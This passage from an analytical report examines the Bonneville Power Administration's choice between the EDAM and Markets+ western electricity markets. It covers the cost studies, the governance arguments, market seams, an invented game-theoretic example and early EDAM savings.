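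*Market boundaries matter* (Bueno and Gomanie, 2026) reports a study that two environmental organisations commissioned from Aurora Energy Research. Aurora modelled the whole West in 2032, keeping power plants and demand the same and varying only the number of markets and how easily power could cross between them. It found that a single market was cheapest.

| Study | Arrangement | Estimated effect per year |
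|---|---|---|
| Brattle | Bonneville in EDAM | Bonneville gains $65 million |
| Brattle | Bonneville in Markets+ | Bonneville's costs rise by $83 million |
| Portland General Electric, before choosing | The company in EDAM | It gains $6.1 to $17.5 million |
| Portland General Electric, before choosing | The company in Markets+ | It gains $8.3 to $8.7 million |
| Aurora | Two markets with the best border rules instead of poor ones | The West saves up to $840 million |

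Portland General Electric's estimates don't clearly favour either market. EDAM could bring it twice as much as Markets+, but the lowest estimate for EDAM is below the lowest for Markets+. Brattle's figures for Bonneville are much further apart, with EDAM ahead by $148 million a year. EDAM's supporters paid for that study, which may have biased it, but Bonneville's critics say the agency's own cost modelling also put EDAM ahead, so the direction of the result is probably more reliable than its size.

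### Why Bonneville chose the smaller market

In May 2025, the Bonneville Power Administration's *Day-Ahead Market Policy* (2025) nevertheless favoured Markets+, mainly because of who makes the market's rules and what those rules are.

California's governor appoints the board of the California ISO, and the state senate confirms the members. The board has delegated authority over the regional markets to a separate body, but Bonneville did not consider this independent enough. The Southwest Power Pool has an independent board. The California ISO wrote the rules for its market, EDAM, itself and decided which suggestions to accept. Bonneville says the operator did not fully address some of the agency's main concerns. Committees of future participants, including Bonneville, worked out the rules for the Southwest Power Pool's market, Markets+.

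Bonneville also preferred the Markets+ rules on how members prove they have enough supply, how prices form, how the operator limits the power of large sellers, who receives congestion rent, and how the market accounts for greenhouse gases. These rules matter a lot to an agency that sells hydropower and owns transmission lines. Markets+ also allows a dam operator to set a maximum for the whole day as well as for each hour. This helps because the same water also has to serve fish, irrigation and flood control.

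Timing also influenced the decision. Bonneville joined the California ISO's real-time market in 2022, eight years after it opened, and concluded from the experience that a market's first members have the most influence on its rules. A utility that waits to see which market works better therefore loses some influence over how either one develops.

Bonneville cited economic analysis in support of its choice, but it did not choose on modelled costs alone. According to the American Public Power Association, its present administrator, Travis Kavulla, says Bonneville judged in its policy that more self-determination and a more suitable design were worth accepting a smaller market. Cost studies leave out much of what worried Bonneville, because they calculate the cheapest way to run the system assuming the operator follows the rules. Kavulla points out that governance matters most in a crisis, when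 power is scarce and expensive. California politicians might then tell their appointees to override the normal procedures, or staff might quietly favour local companies. He adds that such problems occur all over the country.

If Brattle's figures were right, control over the rules and a better design would have to be worth at least $148 million a year to Bonneville. If the only benefit were protection from a political override once every ten years, each override would have to cost the agency about $1.5 billion. The design advantages lower that figure, as does any exaggeration in the study. Bonneville could leave EDAM without a fee, which limits the harm from a bad rule, but a crisis would be over long before it could move to another market.

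Opponents challenged the policy in a federal appeals court, arguing that Bonneville arbitrarily put its concerns about governance ahead of large savings for its customers. They say Markets+ would be the most expensive option even under generous assumptions about trade between the markets, and would raise costs further in dry years and extreme weather, when the system is already under strain. Before the decision, other utilities and a labour union had asked Bonneville to wait for a California law that would create an independent regional body.

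But several associations of Bonneville's customers supported the agency in court. Bonneville covers its costs by selling power and transmission, so its customers would pay for a bad choice. Their support suggests that Bonneville was not acting only on its own preference for independence, though it doesn't prove that the cost estimates are wrong.

### Why this is not a hedonic game

Portland General Electric's benefit from EDAM depends partly on what Bonneville does outside EDAM, so the choice between markets is not a hedonic game, in which a member's benefit depends only on who else is in its coalition. Bonneville currently belongs to neither day-ahead market but trades in the California ISO's real-time market. If it joined Markets+, it would leave that real-time market, and EDAM's members would lose a trading partner even though EDAM's membership had not changed.

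Bonneville's transmission lines have a similar effect. Many of them run through areas whose utilities are joining EDAM, and Bonneville uses other utilities' lines to reach some of its customers. Kavulla warns that if companies in both markets hold rights to the same line, Bonneville might have to keep part of the line's capacity out of the market calculations to avoid overloading it. Some capacity would then go unused, which would hurt both markets.

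The border between two markets is called a seam. Power can cross it, but neither operator sees all the offers on the other side, so a gas plant may run on one side while cheaper wind power goes to waste on the other. The operators can reduce this loss by coordinating, so the value of each market also depends on an agreement between the two.

Game theorists describe such cases with a partition function, which gives each coalition a separate value for every way the other parties could be grouped. This makes the core harder to define, because a group can't work out what it would earn by leaving unless it predicts how everyone else would regroup.

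An invented example shows how governance and borders can affect stability. Utilities P and Q are in market E, and B and R are in market M. Each utility gains 10 a year from each other utility in its own market and 4 from each utility across the border. P and Q also each value E's governance at 7 a year, and B and R each value M's governance at 7. Good border rules would raise the gain from each utility across the border from 4 to 8.

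| Arrangement | P and Q, each | B and R, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two markets, poor border rules | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Everyone in E | 37 | 30 | 134 |
| Everyone in M | 30 | 37 | 134 |
| Two markets, good border rules | 33 | 33 | 132 |

With poor border rules, all four would be better off together in either market. Yet the split is Nash-stable. If B moved to E alone, it would get 10 each from P and Q and 4 from R, or 24, which is less than the 25 it has now. But R would then have 19 and could get 30 by following B, which would also raise B to 30. B's best choice depends on whether it expects R to follow.

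Good border rules remove most of the loss from the split. They also make a merger less likely, because B and R now get 33 in their own market and only 30 if everyone is in E. This may be a good outcome, since the total is 2 below the maximum and no utility has to accept rules it dislikes.

The example also departs from a hedonic game because B's payoff depends on which market it is in, not only on its partners. B gets 30 if everyone is in E and 37 if everyone is in M. In the other cases in this report, a coalition was little more than its members and a division rule. A power market also has an operator, a board and a legal home, and its members care about these too.

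### Savings so far

EDAM saved its members $11.38 million in its first two months and $21.40 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to California ISO's *Cost savings for participants in both markets continue to grow*. Megaw (2026) reports in *Oregonians Could Pay Less for Electricity* that PacifiCorp's share of the early savings was $5.42 million, nearly half. That figure doesn't deduct what PacifiCorp spent to take part.

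The savings are still small compared with those of the older real-time market, which the California ISO puts at $520 million for the same quarter and $9.6 billion since 2014. But only the California ISO and PacifiCorp traded in EDAM during those five months, and the real-time market has many more members. Portland General Electric joined EDAM on 1 October, too late to be included in these figures.

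These are all the operator's own estimates, and they depend on a guess about what members would have done without the market. Staff at California's utility regulator have also asked the operator to explain discrepancies in other data it publishes about EDAM (DiGangi, 2026, *CAISO’s load-balancing EDAM math doesn’t add up, says CPUC staff*). Markets+ won't have any measured savings until after it opens in October 2027, so utilities that choose now have to compare EDAM's early results with a forecast for Markets+.

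### Bonneville reconsiders

When Bonneville proposed joining Markets+ in March 2026, it did not reconsider the reasons for its earlier choice. NIPPC (2026), an association of independent power producers, urged the agency to delay its final decision and consider what had changed since 2025.

The main change was in EDAM's governance. In July 2025, the regional body that oversees the California ISO's shared markets gained primary authority over their rules and the right to submit its own proposals to the federal regulator. California then passed Assembly Bill 825, which allows an independent organisation, the Regional Organization for Western Energy, to take over this authority no earlier than January 2028.

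Kavulla took over Bonneville at the end of June 2026 and promised to review the decision. On 3 September he wrote to the new regional organisation that he would propose changing course if he saw concrete progress on five conditions. *Bonneville eyes switch to CAISO’s EDAM from Southwest Power Pool’s Markets+* (Howland, 2026) describes them as related to governance. They concern an independent board, the organisation's staff and location, a strong role for market participants, protection against interference by a single state, and a reliable basis for investment.

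His letter also gives more weight to the markets' size and borders than the 2025 policy did. By his figures, EDAM's area has average demand of 48 gigawatts and average generation of 39, while both are 19 in the Markets+ area. Because EDAM's area uses more power than it generates, it is an attractive market for a seller like Bonneville. The agency's grid also connects directly with 18 other balancing authorities, so a market border through the Northwest would cause it more trouble than it would cause most others.

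A switch by Bonneville could affect other utilities' choices. Puget Sound Energy, Tacoma Power and the two county utilities plan to join Markets+ in 2028, and Bonneville's lines run throughout their region. If Bonneville joined EDAM instead, these four utilities would be in much the same position as R in the example.

The Bonneville Power Administration's conditions also give it some bargaining power, because EDAM's supporters want its dams and transmission lines in their market. But the new regional organisation had not yet appointed its board when Kavulla wrote, and it can't take over the rules until 2028. Bonneville may therefore have to commit based on promises. In late November 2026, it still planned to publish a draft decision by the end of the year. It could continue towards Markets+, turn to EDAM, stay out of both day-ahead markets or try something else.
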